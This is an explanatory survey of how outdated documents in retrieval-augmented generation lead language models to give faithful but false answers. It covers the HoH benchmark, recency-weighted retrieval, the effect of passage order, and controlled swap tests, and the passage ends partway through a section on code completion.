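# Outdated retrieved information as a cause of false and harmful answers in language models that have the current facts

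## How old facts reach a model, and what counts as a harmful answer

A language model learns from text gathered up to some date, and facts go on changing afterwards. Its parametric knowledge (named after the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts) is what it can state from training alone. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a common way to keep answers current. When someone asks a question, a program fetches documents and adds them to the prompt for the model to use. This works when the documents are right, but a collection that has grown over years often holds both an old and a new statement of the same fact, and either can end up in the prompt.

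For example, a shop's refund policy might say, "Customers may request a refund within 30 days of purchase." The shop later changes 30 to 60 and adds the new page to the index, the searchable store of texts that its support assistant uses, but nobody removes the old page. A customer then asks, "How many days do I have to request a refund?"

The question first goes to the retriever, which scores the stored texts in the index against the question and passes on the best few. Those texts, the question and the shop's standing instructions form the context, which is all the text the model has when it answers. The language model that answers from the retrieved texts is called the reader.

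For this question, the 60-day page is current evidence, a text that states what is correct when the question is asked. The 30-day page is outdated evidence, a genuine text that was once correct but has since been superseded. A page on how long a refund takes to reach a bank account would be a distractor, a text on a closely related subject that doesn't contain the answer. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) similarly sorts retrieved passages into relevant, outdated and distracting.

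### Why both versions match the question

Older retrievers score documents by the words they share with the question. BM25, the standard formula, adds up a score for each shared word. Rare words count for more, repetition adds a little, and length lowers a document's score. The two refund sentences share the same words with the customer's question and have the same length, so BM25 gives them the same score. *TEMPS* (2026), a work on time-aware search, describes BM25 and its older relative TF-IDF as using word overlap alone, with no mechanism for time.

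Many newer retrievers use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The retriever computes an embedding for the question and one for each stored text, then ranks the texts by their cosine similarity to the question, which is highest when the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

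Similarity to the question does not separate the two pages either, according to Xu (2026) in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Xu uses the same change from 30 to 60 days and claims, without measuring it, that the question is almost equally similar to both versions. Xu's test used TF-IDF on an artificial set of company policies, with sixty topics and four versions of each. The plain retriever ranked a superseded version first for 35% of the questions about the current rule.

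Measurements on embeddings also support this, though less directly, because they compare documents with each other and not with a question. *TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an artificial collection of amended rules, including a refund period cut from 30 days to 14. Versions of the same policy had embedding similarities of 0.61 to 0.73, compared with about 0.35 for the candidate documents in two news benchmarks.

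Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested how much changing a single number moves an embedding. They gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the figure, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. The models ranked the right answer higher 54% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, found something similar in 24 models. The two models they examined most closely embedded "2.5 seconds" closer to "7.5 seconds" than to "3 seconds", apparently because the strings look alike.

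An embedding that handled numbers better would still not help with the refund question, because the customer's question contains no number to favour 60 over 30. Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, calls such questions value-agnostic. They name a thing and ask for its present value, but every stored version names the same thing, so incidental differences in wording decide the ranking.

### The date of a document and the period in which its statement holds

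Sorting by date often helps, but the date a text was written is different from the validity period of a statement in it, which is the span of time in which the statement applies. *NUGGETINDEX* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović, 2026) gives two examples: a document from 2023 may discuss events of 2020, and a document from 2018 may state a fact that stays true until 2022.

Suppose the shop published its 60-day page on 1 May, for purchases from 1 June onwards. On 15 May, the newest page in the index gives 60 days, but the right answer for something bought that day is 30. On 15 June, the limit is still 30 days for a lamp bought on 25 May but 60 days for the same lamp bought on 2 June. If an employee copies the old terms into a new help article in July, the newest text in the index will be wrong for most people who ask.

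Nam and colleagues include such leftovers in their collection under the name of legacy exceptions. One is a rule that students who enrolled before 2021 follow the old graduation requirements, so that a question about a student from 2020 needs the older clause. Their method therefore keeps the time at which a document entered the database apart from the times its text refers to. The main term of their time score is a distance between the moment *t* that the question concerns and the validity period [*s*, *e*] of the clause:

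- zero, if *t* lies between *s* and *e*;
- otherwise the smaller of |*t* − *s*| and |*t* − *e*|.

For the lamp bought on 25 May, the distance to the 30-day rule is zero and the distance to the 60-day rule is seven days. These distances are easy to calculate from a period's start and end dates, but many texts do not state them. When a sentence has no explicit dates, Zerhoudi and colleagues' system starts the period at the document's date and leaves the end open. It closes the period later if revision history or a well-supported newer statement allows it.

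Whether a text is outdated thus depends on the question. In one experiment in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) keep an old recommendation word for word and change only the date of the question, so the same text is right in one trial and superseded in another.

### Faithful to the sources and false about the world

Once the texts are in the context, two kinds of knowledge conflict can arise. Two supplied texts can disagree with each other, as when both refund pages reach the prompt, or a supplied text can disagree with the model's parametric knowledge, which it learned in training. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) identifies updated information as a common cause of the second kind, referring to new documents that contradict what a model learned earlier. The reverse also happens, when a document was written before a fact changed and the model was trained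 after.

The reader can respond to a conflict by giving the current value, the old value, or a value that appears in no source, or by abstaining (declining to answer, or saying that the answer is unknown). It can also combine parts of the old and current information. If the old policy required the original packaging and the new 60-day policy does not, "60 days, in the original packaging" describes a policy the shop never had. Zerhoudi and colleagues warn of such merged answers, and *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) counts "hybrid old–new responses" separately from responses that only retain superseded guidance.

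Judging these answers requires two separate tests. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a factuality error, which contradicts real-world facts, from a faithfulness error, which departs from the prompt or the supplied text. Its example of a faithfulness error is a summary claiming that the US drug regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine when the article reports an approval. The refund question shows how an answer can pass one test and fail the other. The table assumes that the 60-day rule covers the purchase.

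| Pages in the context | Answer | Faithful to the context? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-day page | 60 days | yes | yes |
| 60-day page | 30 days | no | no |
| 30-day page | 30 days | yes | no |
| 30-day page | 60 days, from training | no | yes |
| both pages | 30 days | one page supports it, the other contradicts it | no |
| both pages | 45 days | no | no |

An answer copied from an outdated page is faithful to its source but false. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question-answering agents for companies, scores correctness and faithfulness separately and notes that a response may be faithful but incorrect. Outdated evidence is not among the reasons it gives, which include answers that admit to missing evidence when the question was answerable. But outdated evidence also produces faithful, incorrect answers, and they are stated with more confidence than answers that admit to missing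 evidence.

Some commercial safeguards check only whether the supplied sources support an answer. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that scores from 0 to 1 how closely an answer agrees with a set of reference texts, which the service labels "facts". A perfect score requires that these texts entail every claim in the answer, so "You have 30 days" would score 1 against the 30-day page. A comparable Microsoft service has an optional correction feature, still in preview, that rewrites unsupported answers to fit the sources. If a model given the 30-day page correctly answered 60 from its training, this feature could replace the true answer with a false one. Both services help catch invented claims, but neither can detect that a source is out of date unless something in the supplied texts shows it.

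### Three meanings of harm

Researchers use "harmful" to mean quite different things, and how alarming their titles and abstracts sound depends largely on which meaning the reader assumes.

In some benchmarks, "harmful" is a scoring label for a wrong answer. Ouyang and colleagues give 1 point for a "perfect" answer, 0 for a "missing" one, in which the model expresses uncertainty, and −1 for a "harmful" one, which is incorrect or misleading. The average score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong scores 20%, and so does a model that gets 20 right and abstains on the other 80. The rule reasonably treats abstaining as better than a confident error, but it also labels low-stakes errors as harmful, such as naming last season's football coach.

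A second meaning is advice that could injure someone or cause them a loss. The customer who is told "30 days" on day 45 gives up on money the shop owes. Ahmed and colleagues use more serious reversals from medicine and law. Doctors once routinely gave beta-blockers after a heart attack even to patients whose hearts still pumped normally, but guidelines later withdrew or narrowed that advice. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ended the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades, so a legal argument that still relies on it may fail. Ahmed and colleagues record only whether a model gives the current or the superseded answer. Harm to a person who acts on the answer is therefore an inference, and it is a stronger one for a drug than for a deprecated software command.

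"Harmful" can also describe content that a model should refuse to produce, such as working instructions for a weapon. Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests and behave as intended through safety tuning, a stage of training that follows the main phase. An outdated refund policy is not harmful in this sense. A document's age has little to do with this kind of harm, since dangerous instructions can be up to date. Whether supplied documents weaken refusals is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

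Ahmed and colleagues use "poisoning" for genuine text that has gone out of date. The term can be confusing because it also refers to deliberate attacks, in which someone plants false or manipulative text in a document store.

### Where the old version sits when the model answers

The experiments on outdated evidence place the old version in one of three positions, and each position tests a different part of the system.

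Sometimes the context contains both the old and the new version of a fact. A wrong answer is then the language model's failure rather than the retriever's, because the right answer was there to read. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) studies this case because a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish a system that never retrieved the update from one that retrieved it and ignored it. The paper tests models on numbered statements in which a higher number replaces a lower one. In one example, an early statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, a later one names Thomas Kyd, and the instructions make Kyd the correct answer. But Beaumarchais is the real author, so the correct answer conflicts with both the earlier statement and the model's training. This makes it harder to say how much of an error comes from the earlier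 statement's age alone.

In another set of experiments, the context contains only the old version of a fact, but the model can state the new one from training. To check that it can, Ahmed and colleagues first ask each question with no document. They count a failure only when the model answers correctly without the document and then wrongly after receiving the outdated text. A national treatment guideline fits this case better than the refund example, since a small shop's terms are unlikely to be in anyone's training data.

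The third position is a store that holds both versions, from which the retriever draws a few items for each question. The outcome depends on which items it draws, and Murshed separates the possible faults. The top item can be stale (the right fact with an outdated value) or a miss (a different fact), and the set of items can be contaminated (containing both current and outdated versions of the fact). The shop could prevent the problem by deleting the old page, and some memory systems try to retire old facts automatically. But the shop may need the 30-day text for purchases made under it, and an assistant that searches the web can't control other people's copies.

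Retrieving from the store can lead to either of the other two situations. If the retriever returns both refund pages, the model has to choose between them. If it returns only the 30-day page, a correct answer depends on whether the model learned the 60-day rule in training. If the model didn't learn it, it has no source for the correct answer, and the best it can do is abstain or give the old figure with its date.

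## Edited Wikipedia facts: the HoH benchmark

HoH, short for "How Outdated information Harms Retrieval-Augmented Generation", covers several of these situations with one set of questions. Ouyang and colleagues presented it in July 2025 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Some of its tests search a collection that holds old and new versions of the same articles. Others skip the search and give the model both versions of a fact, only the old version, or no document. The tested models date from 2024, so their error rates are a poor guide to today's assistants, but the differences between the conditions are more informative.

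### From Wikipedia edits to questions

Ouyang and colleagues compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia, from 1 June to 1 November 2024, leaving out only very short articles. A diff program, the kind of tool programmers use to see what changed between two versions of a file, matched the old and new text of each article sentence by sentence. Over the five intervals it found about 3.7 million altered pairs of sentences. Most edits do not change a fact, so the researchers filtered the pairs in stages:

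- Simple rules removed spelling corrections, substitutions such as "United States" for "USA", and edits that only added or only deleted text. About 943,000 pairs remained.
- A small language model, which the researchers had trained on roughly 2,000 hand-labelled pairs, removed other edits that left the facts alone. It was right on 96.8% of test pairs, and about 134,000 pairs remained.
- Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, read both sentences in each remaining pair and wrote a question that the two sentences answer differently. A language model then reviewed the result, and pairs that failed three times dropped out.

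This produced 96,124 questions, each with a current answer, at least one outdated answer, and the sentences that support them. About 96% have only one outdated answer. Human annotators checked 500 of them and found at least 98% acceptable on each criterion.

A good example is "Who is the current Master of the Horse?", which asks about a post in the British royal household. The answer is Lord de Mauley in the June snapshot and Lord Ashton of Hyde in the July snapshot. Some other questions are weaker examples. One asks what the median income "was" in Otago, New Zealand, compared with the national figure. The outdated answer gives $30,000 for Otago and the current one gives $39,100. Incomes do not rise by 30% in a month, so the edit most likely replaced the statistic with a later year's, and the old figure may still be right for its own year. Another question asks which match the Jamaican football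 team had last played when an editor updated the players' statistics, which few people would want to know.

The filtering also checks only whether two sentences contradict each other. If an editor corrects a mistake, HoH would label the earlier sentence outdated even though it was never true. These problems don't make the benchmark useless, but some of its "outdated" answers are not strictly outdated.

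For the main tests, the researchers sorted the questions into ten clusters and drew 1,000 from each. Every prompt with documents included the current date, 1 November 2024, and the date each document was last modified, so the model could tell which of two versions was newer. These prompts also instructed the model to give a short, up-to-date answer or the word "Unsure".

### What the score measures

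In the reader tests, the researchers chose the passages themselves. When Llama-3.1-70B received one current and one outdated passage, ordered by relevance to the question, it answered 83.00% of the questions correctly, abstained on 6.95% and got 10.05% wrong. Its score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, is 83.00 − 10.05 = 72.95.

The same model scored 89.12 with a distractor in place of the outdated passage, and 87.98 with six distractors. One outdated passage lowered the score by about 16 points more than one distractor did, while five extra distractors lowered it by about one point. Smaller models lost more points. With one current and one outdated passage, Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.93 and Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 33.93. With the current passage and two distractors, they scored 84.49 and 73.13.

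"Harmful" here means only incorrect or misleading. Another copy of Llama-3.1-70B graded the answers, with instructions to mark each one correct if it matched the reference answer, unsure if it explicitly expressed uncertainty, and harmful otherwise. Naming Lord de Mauley as Master of the Horse in November 2024 therefore counts as harmful.

The grader is a language model, but the answers are short and it is given the reference answer. When the researchers checked its grades by hand, precision and recall were at least 98.5% in every category. Using a model as the grader is still a reasonable concern, especially when the same model wrote the questions and is one of the models under test. The doubtful reference answers are a bigger concern, because a grader can apply them perfectly and still mark a defensible answer wrong.

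### The recall cost of preferring recent pages

Ouyang and colleagues loaded 219,463 articles, including current and historical versions, into a search engine that uses BM25. The top five results included at least one current article for 87% of questions and at least one outdated article for 88%.

They then made the engine discount older documents, using a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve to lower a document's score with age. The top-five hit rate fell from 88% to 50% for outdated articles, but it also fell from 87% to 70% for current ones. The loss for current articles was smaller in the top 50 but did not disappear, with a hit rate of 83% with the discount and 96% without it.

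The discount also pushes down old documents that are still correct. HoH's current evidence for the Master of the Horse carries the date 1 July, four months before the date in the prompt. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) uses a simpler discount that makes the problem easy to see:

score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × 0.5^(age / *h*)

Here α sets the weight of similarity against recency, and *h* is the half-life of the recency term, in days. The defaults are α = 0.7 and *h* = 14 days. Suppose the July article has a similarity of 0.80 to the question, and an irrelevant article from 1 November has a similarity of 0.50. The July article is 123 days old, so its recency term is almost zero and it scores 0.56. The irrelevant article scores 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65 and ranks above it.

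A half-life of a year would fix this, since the July article would score about 0.80, but the superseded June article, with the same similarity, would score about 0.78 and probably reach the reader too. A shorter half-life would separate the two versions more, but it would also rank correct pages too low when nobody has needed to change them. The best rate of decay also depends on the subject. In *Chronofy* (2026), it ranged from zero for stable medical diagnoses to a high rate for political events.

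HoH's next retrieval step, in which an embedding model picks five passages from the search engine's top twenty articles, did not improve the balance between current and outdated evidence. With the discount on, the twenty articles included a current one for 78% of questions and an outdated one for 59%. After BGE-M3, the better of the two embedding models tested, picked its passages, the rates were 73% and 55%, both about 93% of their earlier values.

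Two methods designed for questions about time, TempRALM and MRAG, reduced the outdated passages further but lost many current ones:

| Method, with BGE-M3 | Current passage in top five | Outdated passage in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73% | 55% |
| TempRALM | 47% | 24% |
| MRAG | 32% | 6% |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that finding current evidence inherently conflicts with excluding outdated evidence. Later results suggest that this is too strong. *Re3* (Cao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping group, used HoH's data to build a retrieval test in which each question has several versions of the same passage. BGE-M3 ranked the current version first for 38% of questions, although its input included the dates, and its top-five hit rate was 85%. TempRALM ranked the current version first for 60% with no loss in top-five hit rate, which was 86%. The new method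 in *Re3* ranked it first for 65%, but its top-five hit rate fell to 77%.

*FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested rerankers, which reorder a retriever's first results, on old and new Wikipedia revisions. It scored each method out of 100 by how near the top it placed the right passages. The original reranker scored 62 on changing facts and 61 on unchanging ones. TempRALM raised the first score to 78 but cut the second to 40. MRAG also reached 78 on changing facts and lost less than two points on unchanging ones. Rewriting the reranker's instructions did about as well as MRAG, at 79 and 59. Instructions are better than a fixed discount because they can tell the reranker to consider recency only when the question calls for it.

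These methods still leave many errors. An and colleagues tested 19 existing rerankers and found that 84% to 98% of the passages wrongly ranked above the right one were obsolete. That share depends partly on how many obsolete passages the researchers put among the candidates.

Zerhoudi and colleagues took recency preference to its extreme on TimeQA, a set of questions tied to particular times, by deleting every version but the newest. Conflicting answers almost disappeared, but the system found none of the facts it needed.

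### The order of the passages

Ouyang and colleagues tried three ways of ordering the passages when both versions are in the prompt: by relevance, from newest to oldest, and from oldest to newest. The table gives the scores with one current and one outdated passage, first alone and then with five distractors added. The figures for GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, come from a smaller sample of 1,000 questions.

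| Model | Distractors | By relevance | Newest first | Oldest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0 | 72.95 | 83.88 | 61.04 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 | 63.88 | 75.06 | 51.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 50.93 | 55.55 | 44.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 49.24 | 32.46 | 39.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 33.93 | 7.76 | 61.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 33.44 | −2.77 | 44.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 65.5 | 58.0 | 71.4 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 63.6 | 60.9 | 61.4 |

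Llama-3.1-70B did best when the current passage came first, and Qwen2.5-7B when it came last. Reordering the same two passages changed Qwen's score by 54 points, although both passages were dated and the instructions asked for the most recent information. GPT-4o also did better with the current passage last, but by much less, and with five distractors its scores in the two date orders were almost the same.

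Qwen's lowest score, −2.77, is its share of right answers (37.92%) minus its share of wrong ones (40.69%). Ouyang and colleagues describe this result as worse than random guessing, which is misleading because a model that guessed at random among all possible names and numbers would score close to −100. A model that always abstained would score 0, but the only kind of guessing that would average 0 is a coin toss between the two supplied answers. Qwen did slightly worse than a coin toss, since 48% of the answers it gave were right.

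The order of the passages also affects how damaging outdated evidence appears. HoH reports in its introduction that outdated evidence lowers the performance of mainstream models by at least 20%, even when the current evidence is present. But the drop was much smaller for Llama-3.1-70B when the newest passage came first and there were no distractors. It scored 83.88, about five points below its score when a distractor replaced the outdated passage.

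Longer answers did not remove the effect. When the researchers let the models write freely, again with five distractors, Qwen scored −4.12 with the newest passage first and 51.45 with the oldest first. Newer models seem less sensitive to order. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) tested models on conflicting dated sources and found that accuracy was generally higher when the most recent source came later in the prompt. Google's Gemma models stayed accurate in either order, but some versions of Qwen3, the successor to Qwen2.5, remained sensitive to it. A developer who sorts passages by date should test the order on the model in use, because the order that helped Llama-3.1-70B was the worst one for Qwen.

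### Only the outdated passage, or no passage

The largest differences appear when the current evidence is missing. The three open models mostly abstained when they had no documents, but mostly gave wrong answers when they were given an outdated passage and one distractor.

| Model | No document: abstained | No document: wrong | Outdated passage: abstained | Outdated passage: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
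| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.03% | 28.59% | 5.01% | 83.07% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.84% | 15.07% | 9.31% | 79.73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.21% | 2.13% | 20.58% | 71.21% |

Both prompts told the model to reply "Unsure" if it was not sure, so the instructions don't explain the change. A relevant document made the models much more likely to answer. Under HoH's scoring, an outdated document is therefore far worse than none. Llama-3.1-70B's score fell from −19.21 with no document to −71.15 with an outdated one.

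It is harder to say what the models should have done. Their training data stopped before the facts changed, so they could not have known the current answers. The only sign that a document might be outdated was the gap between its date and the date in the prompt, which is weak evidence. The outdated Otago passage is dated 1 October 2024, while the current passage on the Master of the Horse is dated 1 July. A model that abstained whenever a document was more than two months old would withhold Lord Ashton's name but still give the old income figure.

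For many purposes the best reply would be the old value with its date, such as "Lord de Mauley, as of June 2024", which is true and shows the user where to check. HoH's grading rule would probably mark this reply as harmful because it neither matches the reference answer nor expresses uncertainty. The rule rightly penalises an old value stated as current, but it gives no credit for including the date.

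Some passages labelled as distractors also probably contain the current answer. Qwen answered under 1% of questions correctly without documents, but 8% with an outdated passage and a distractor, neither of which should contain the current answer. For Llama-3.1-70B, the share of correct answers rose from 12% to 16% as the number of distractors increased from one to six. This effect is far too small to explain an increase of more than fifty percentage points in wrong answers.

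### Recognising an outdated answer and giving it anyway

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the models can tell current from outdated information. In a separate prompt, they gave a model a question, the documents and a proposed response, and asked whether the response was the most relevant and current one, assuming the latest documents were present. They call it current awareness when a model accepts current information as up to date, and outdated awareness when it recognises outdated information as no longer current.

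They then sorted the questions by these two judgements and looked at how often the same model had answered correctly. For Llama-3.1-70B the results were:

| Accepts the current answer | Rejects the outdated answer | Right | Unsure | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 93.24% | 2.54% | 4.22% |
| yes | no | 76.49% | 0.25% | 23.25% |
| no | yes | 52.42% | 11.64% | 35.94% |
| no | no | 24.70% | 2.63% | 72.67% |

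In the third row, the model recognises the outdated answer as outdated, yet 35.9% of its own answers are wrong, compared with 23.3% when it recognises only the current answer. Ouyang and colleagues infer that a model may still use information it has identified as outdated, and suggest that models may need further training to act on what they recognise.

The inference is plausible, but this row is weak evidence for it. In the test, the model judges a response, not the date of a passage. A model in the third row has rejected both the outdated answer and the current one, so it may just tend to reject answers. It would then be counted as recognising outdated information without having compared the two versions. The higher rate of "Unsure" answers in that row fits this explanation. The gap also appears only in the largest model. The two middle rows have 24.3% and 23.6% wrong answers for Llama-3.1-8B,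 and 21.8% and 22.3% for Qwen2.5-7B.

The last row needs similar care, because a model that gets both judgements wrong has accepted the outdated answer and rejected the current one. Its 72.7% rate of wrong answers on these questions is therefore close to a second measurement of the same preference.

The first row is better evidence. There, the model judged both answers correctly but still answered wrong 4.2% of the time, compared with 7.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 6.4% for Qwen. These are the clearest cases where a model recognized the correct answer but didn't give it, and they are fairly rare. Some may involve an error other than repeating the old value.

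Such cases can occur because the two prompts set different tasks. A model checking a proposed answer has one value to compare with the documents, but a model answering the question itself has to produce a value, and the order or wording of the passages can lead it to give the old one. Something similar happens without documents. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) selected facts for which four open models could produce the newer version when the prompt included a cue about time. The models still preferred the older version at rates of 4% to 10%.

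The link between awareness and correct answers in HoH is also only a correlation, which could arise because some questions are easier than others. If two passages state their facts plainly and differ in one obvious name, a model will probably judge the passages correctly and answer correctly too, without the first causing the second. HoH tested awareness separately from answering, so it can't show whether one causes the other. An experiment could test this by having a model label each passage as current or outdated before it answers, and comparing its errors with those it makes on the same questions without labeling.

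### Old text outside Wikipedia

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their outdated documents are unusually similar to the current ones, because most are earlier versions of the same article. Outdated information on the web comes from many sources and differs much more from current information. HoH's retrieval task is therefore probably harder than usual, since two versions of an article may differ only in one value and a date. For the model that answers from the retrieved documents, web pages could be either easier or harder than HoH's documents. An old news report often mentions other events that reveal its age, which would help the model recognize it as outdated. But several websites may repeat the old value while only one gives the new value, and many pages have no reliable date, whereas HoH provides one for every document. HoH's monthly snapshots also miss facts that change faster,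 such as share prices.

Another limit is that HoH doesn't isolate the effect of age. Ouyang and colleagues compare outdated passages with distractors, but an outdated passage also offers a rival answer, in almost the same words as the current passage. A made-up passage naming a third person as Master of the Horse might mislead the model just as often. Poikarayil and colleagues kept the amount of text equal by replacing one unrelated statement with an obsolete one, and found more errors, including in the newer Qwen3. But the obsolete statement also introduced a competing answer, so their comparison doesn't fully isolate age either.

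## Old and new versions side by side: tests that isolate the cause

HoH shows that outdated passages make models' answers worse, but its passages differ in many ways. Several smaller experiments control more of those differences by changing a single sentence in a prompt, or by varying only how often a value changes, and then measuring how often the model returns an old value.

### One statement swapped out of four

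Poikarayil and colleagues published the most tightly controlled of these tests in October 2026. It uses FactConsolidation, a public test of memory in AI agents (models that work through tasks over many steps or sessions and keep notes between them). The shorter of FactConsolidation's two lists has 455 numbered statements and 100 questions. For 74 of the questions, the list contains both an old answer and a newer one.

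For each of these 74 questions, the researchers built two prompts, each with four statements. Prompt A had the newest statement and three unrelated ones. Prompt B had the newest statement, the old one, and two of the unrelated ones from Prompt A. The unrelated statements shared no content words with the question. Both prompts instructed the model to use only the supplied statements, "even when they contradict ordinary world knowledge", and to treat higher numbers as newer. A model that followed these instructions would answer every question correctly in both prompts.

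For example, when asked in prompt A who wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, both tested models gave the newer answer, "Thomas Kyd". Prompt B replaced an unrelated statement with the old one naming Pierre Beaumarchais, and both models switched to his name, although the Kyd statement was still there.

| Model | Right in prompt A | Right in prompt B | Changed from the new value to the old |
|---|---|---|---|
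| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 of 74 (100%) | 33 of 74 (44.6%) | 41 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74 of 74 (100%) | 65 of 74 (87.8%) | 9 |

No answer changed from wrong to right, and all 50 that changed from right to wrong gave the old value. The two prompts were almost exactly the same length and both contained the update, so neither extra text nor a missing update can explain the drop. HoH's comparison with distractors found an effect in the same direction, but its passages were less closely matched.

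The result comes from only two models in one family, and the researchers had already used the same 74 questions to develop their instructions. Qwen3-14B also ran with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, because in a first attempt the reasoning used up the space allowed for the answer. It might do better with reasoning on and more space. Even so, nine errors in 74 is a lot when the prompt includes the rule for choosing between the two versions.

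### More evidence, lower accuracy

Another test on the same list used Qwen2.5-7B. BM25 picked the statements, and the researchers varied how many tokens (words and pieces of words) it could pass to the model.

| Budget | Statements, on average | All 100 questions | 74 with an old and a new answer | 26 with one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 4 | 45% | 25.7% | 100% |
| 128 tokens | 9 | 40% | 20.3% | 96.2% |
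| 256 tokens | 17 | 36% | 16.2% | 92.3% |
| 512 tokens | 34 | 32% | 12.2% | 88.5% |

Accuracy fell from 45% at 64 tokens to 32% at 512, although the prompt contained the newest statement for every question at every budget. It also always contained the old statement for the 74 questions that had one. The larger budgets therefore added more text around an existing conflict, and the model resolved it correctly less often. The model answered fourteen questions correctly only at 64 tokens and one only at 512. Of those fourteen answers, ten changed to the familiar real-world value, such as England as the country where football began, and four changed to "UNKNOWN". On the longer list, which has 2,310 statements, accuracy fell from 69% to 58% between the same two budgets.

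The table also shows that most of the damage is present with only four statements. Trimming the context from 34 statements to four would raise accuracy on the updated questions only from 12% to 26%. When the researchers used the known answers to select only the newest statement, the model got 71 of the 74 right. This works only as a diagnostic, since a real system doesn't know the answer in advance, but it suggests that removing the old version matters far more than shortening the prompt.

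Four statements gave 25.7% here and 44.6% in the swap test, probably for two reasons. BM25's extra statements share words with the question, which makes them stronger distractors than the unrelated ones in the swap test. The researchers also ran the budget test before they settled on their final instructions, and the instructions had a large effect. An earlier version encouraged the model to answer "UNKNOWN" when in doubt. With that version, Qwen2.5-7B got 39 of the 74 questions right in the equivalent of prompt A and nine in the equivalent of prompt B.

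Under the earlier instructions, the model abstained about equally often with the old statement (38 times) and without it (34 times), so the conflict between the two statements did not cause the abstentions. When the prompt contained only the newest statement, the model still answered "UNKNOWN" to 46 of the 74 questions. Nothing else in the prompt contradicted that statement, so the most likely cause of these abstentions is the model's training.

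### When the old answer is also the familiar one

The Figaro question is typical of FactConsolidation, whose updates are mostly false in the real world. Among the 50 lost answers, the list changes the capital of Australia from Canberra to Oderzo, the official language of Japan from Japanese to Swedish, and Elvis Presley's spouse from Priscilla Presley to Charles the Bold, a fifteenth-century duke. In nearly every case, a model would have learned the old value in training. When Qwen2.5-7B answered without any statements, it gave the newest value for none of the 74 updated questions but got 19 of the other 26 right.

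One answer from Qwen2.5-7B shows the influence of training even without an old statement in the prompt. The newest statement about the capital of France names Harare, and prompt A contained no statement naming Paris. The model wrote "Harare", added that a false statement had replaced it, and ended with "Paris". The scoring program marked the answer correct because it found "Harare" in the text.

Poikarayil and colleagues therefore do not claim that age alone causes the errors. To separate the causes, they suggest either reversing which value comes later, so that the familiar one is sometimes the update, or using names that no model has seen.

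Older research suggests their caution is justified. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) collected questions that a model answered wrongly without a document, then gave it a real document containing the right answer. For example, a model might answer that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, while the document says cholera. Across six sets of questions, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral kept their original wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. But they were more likely to keep it when it also appeared somewhere in the document. Kortukov and colleagues call this tendency parametric bias.

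Earlier experiments had reported that models kept their own answer much more often, in up to 75% of cases on one set of news questions. Those experiments made their conflicting documents by swapping names, which could produce absurd text, such as a passage that put the fashion designer Mary Quant in charge of the gates of heaven. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) instead used a language model to write more coherent false documents. As Kortukov and colleagues summarise, models accepted a single false document more readily when it looked realistic, but when they had several sources they often preferred the one that agreed with their training.

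These models are several generations old, and a wrong belief about Tesla differs from an outdated one, but the pattern still fits the swap test well. A model usually accepts a new fact when the prompt contains only that fact. Adding the old version creates the condition that Kortukov and colleagues found risky, because the prompt then also contains the answer the model already tends to give.

For real changes, the bias can favor either the old or the new version, depending on whether the model was trained before or after the change. Real updates are also rarely as implausible as Swedish in Japan. The drop to 44.6% is therefore probably larger than the same model would show on ordinary updates, although nobody has run the swap test on those.

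An outdated passage can evidently also mislead a model even when training has given it little familiarity with the old answer. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 97% of HoH's questions when it had no documents, so it seems to have had few firm beliefs about those facts. Yet an outdated passage beside the current one still often misled it.

### An old function signature beside the new one

Researchers can use software to test models that know little about the answer beforehand. Helper functions are small pieces of code that other parts of a program call. A function's signature lists its inputs, called arguments. When developers add or remove an argument, calls written for the old signature may stop working. Coding assistants retrieve code from elsewhere in a project to learn its signatures, and they can retrieve an old signature if nobody has refreshed the index.

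In *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 17 such changes from the histories of five public Python projects. A model had to complete a short function that calls the changed helper. One such helper, `_nullpager` in the Click library, prints text without formatting. Its old version takes three arguments and its current version takes two. The prompts hid the dates and gave the two versions neutral labels. The researchers discarded an earlier run because its labels hinted at which version was current.

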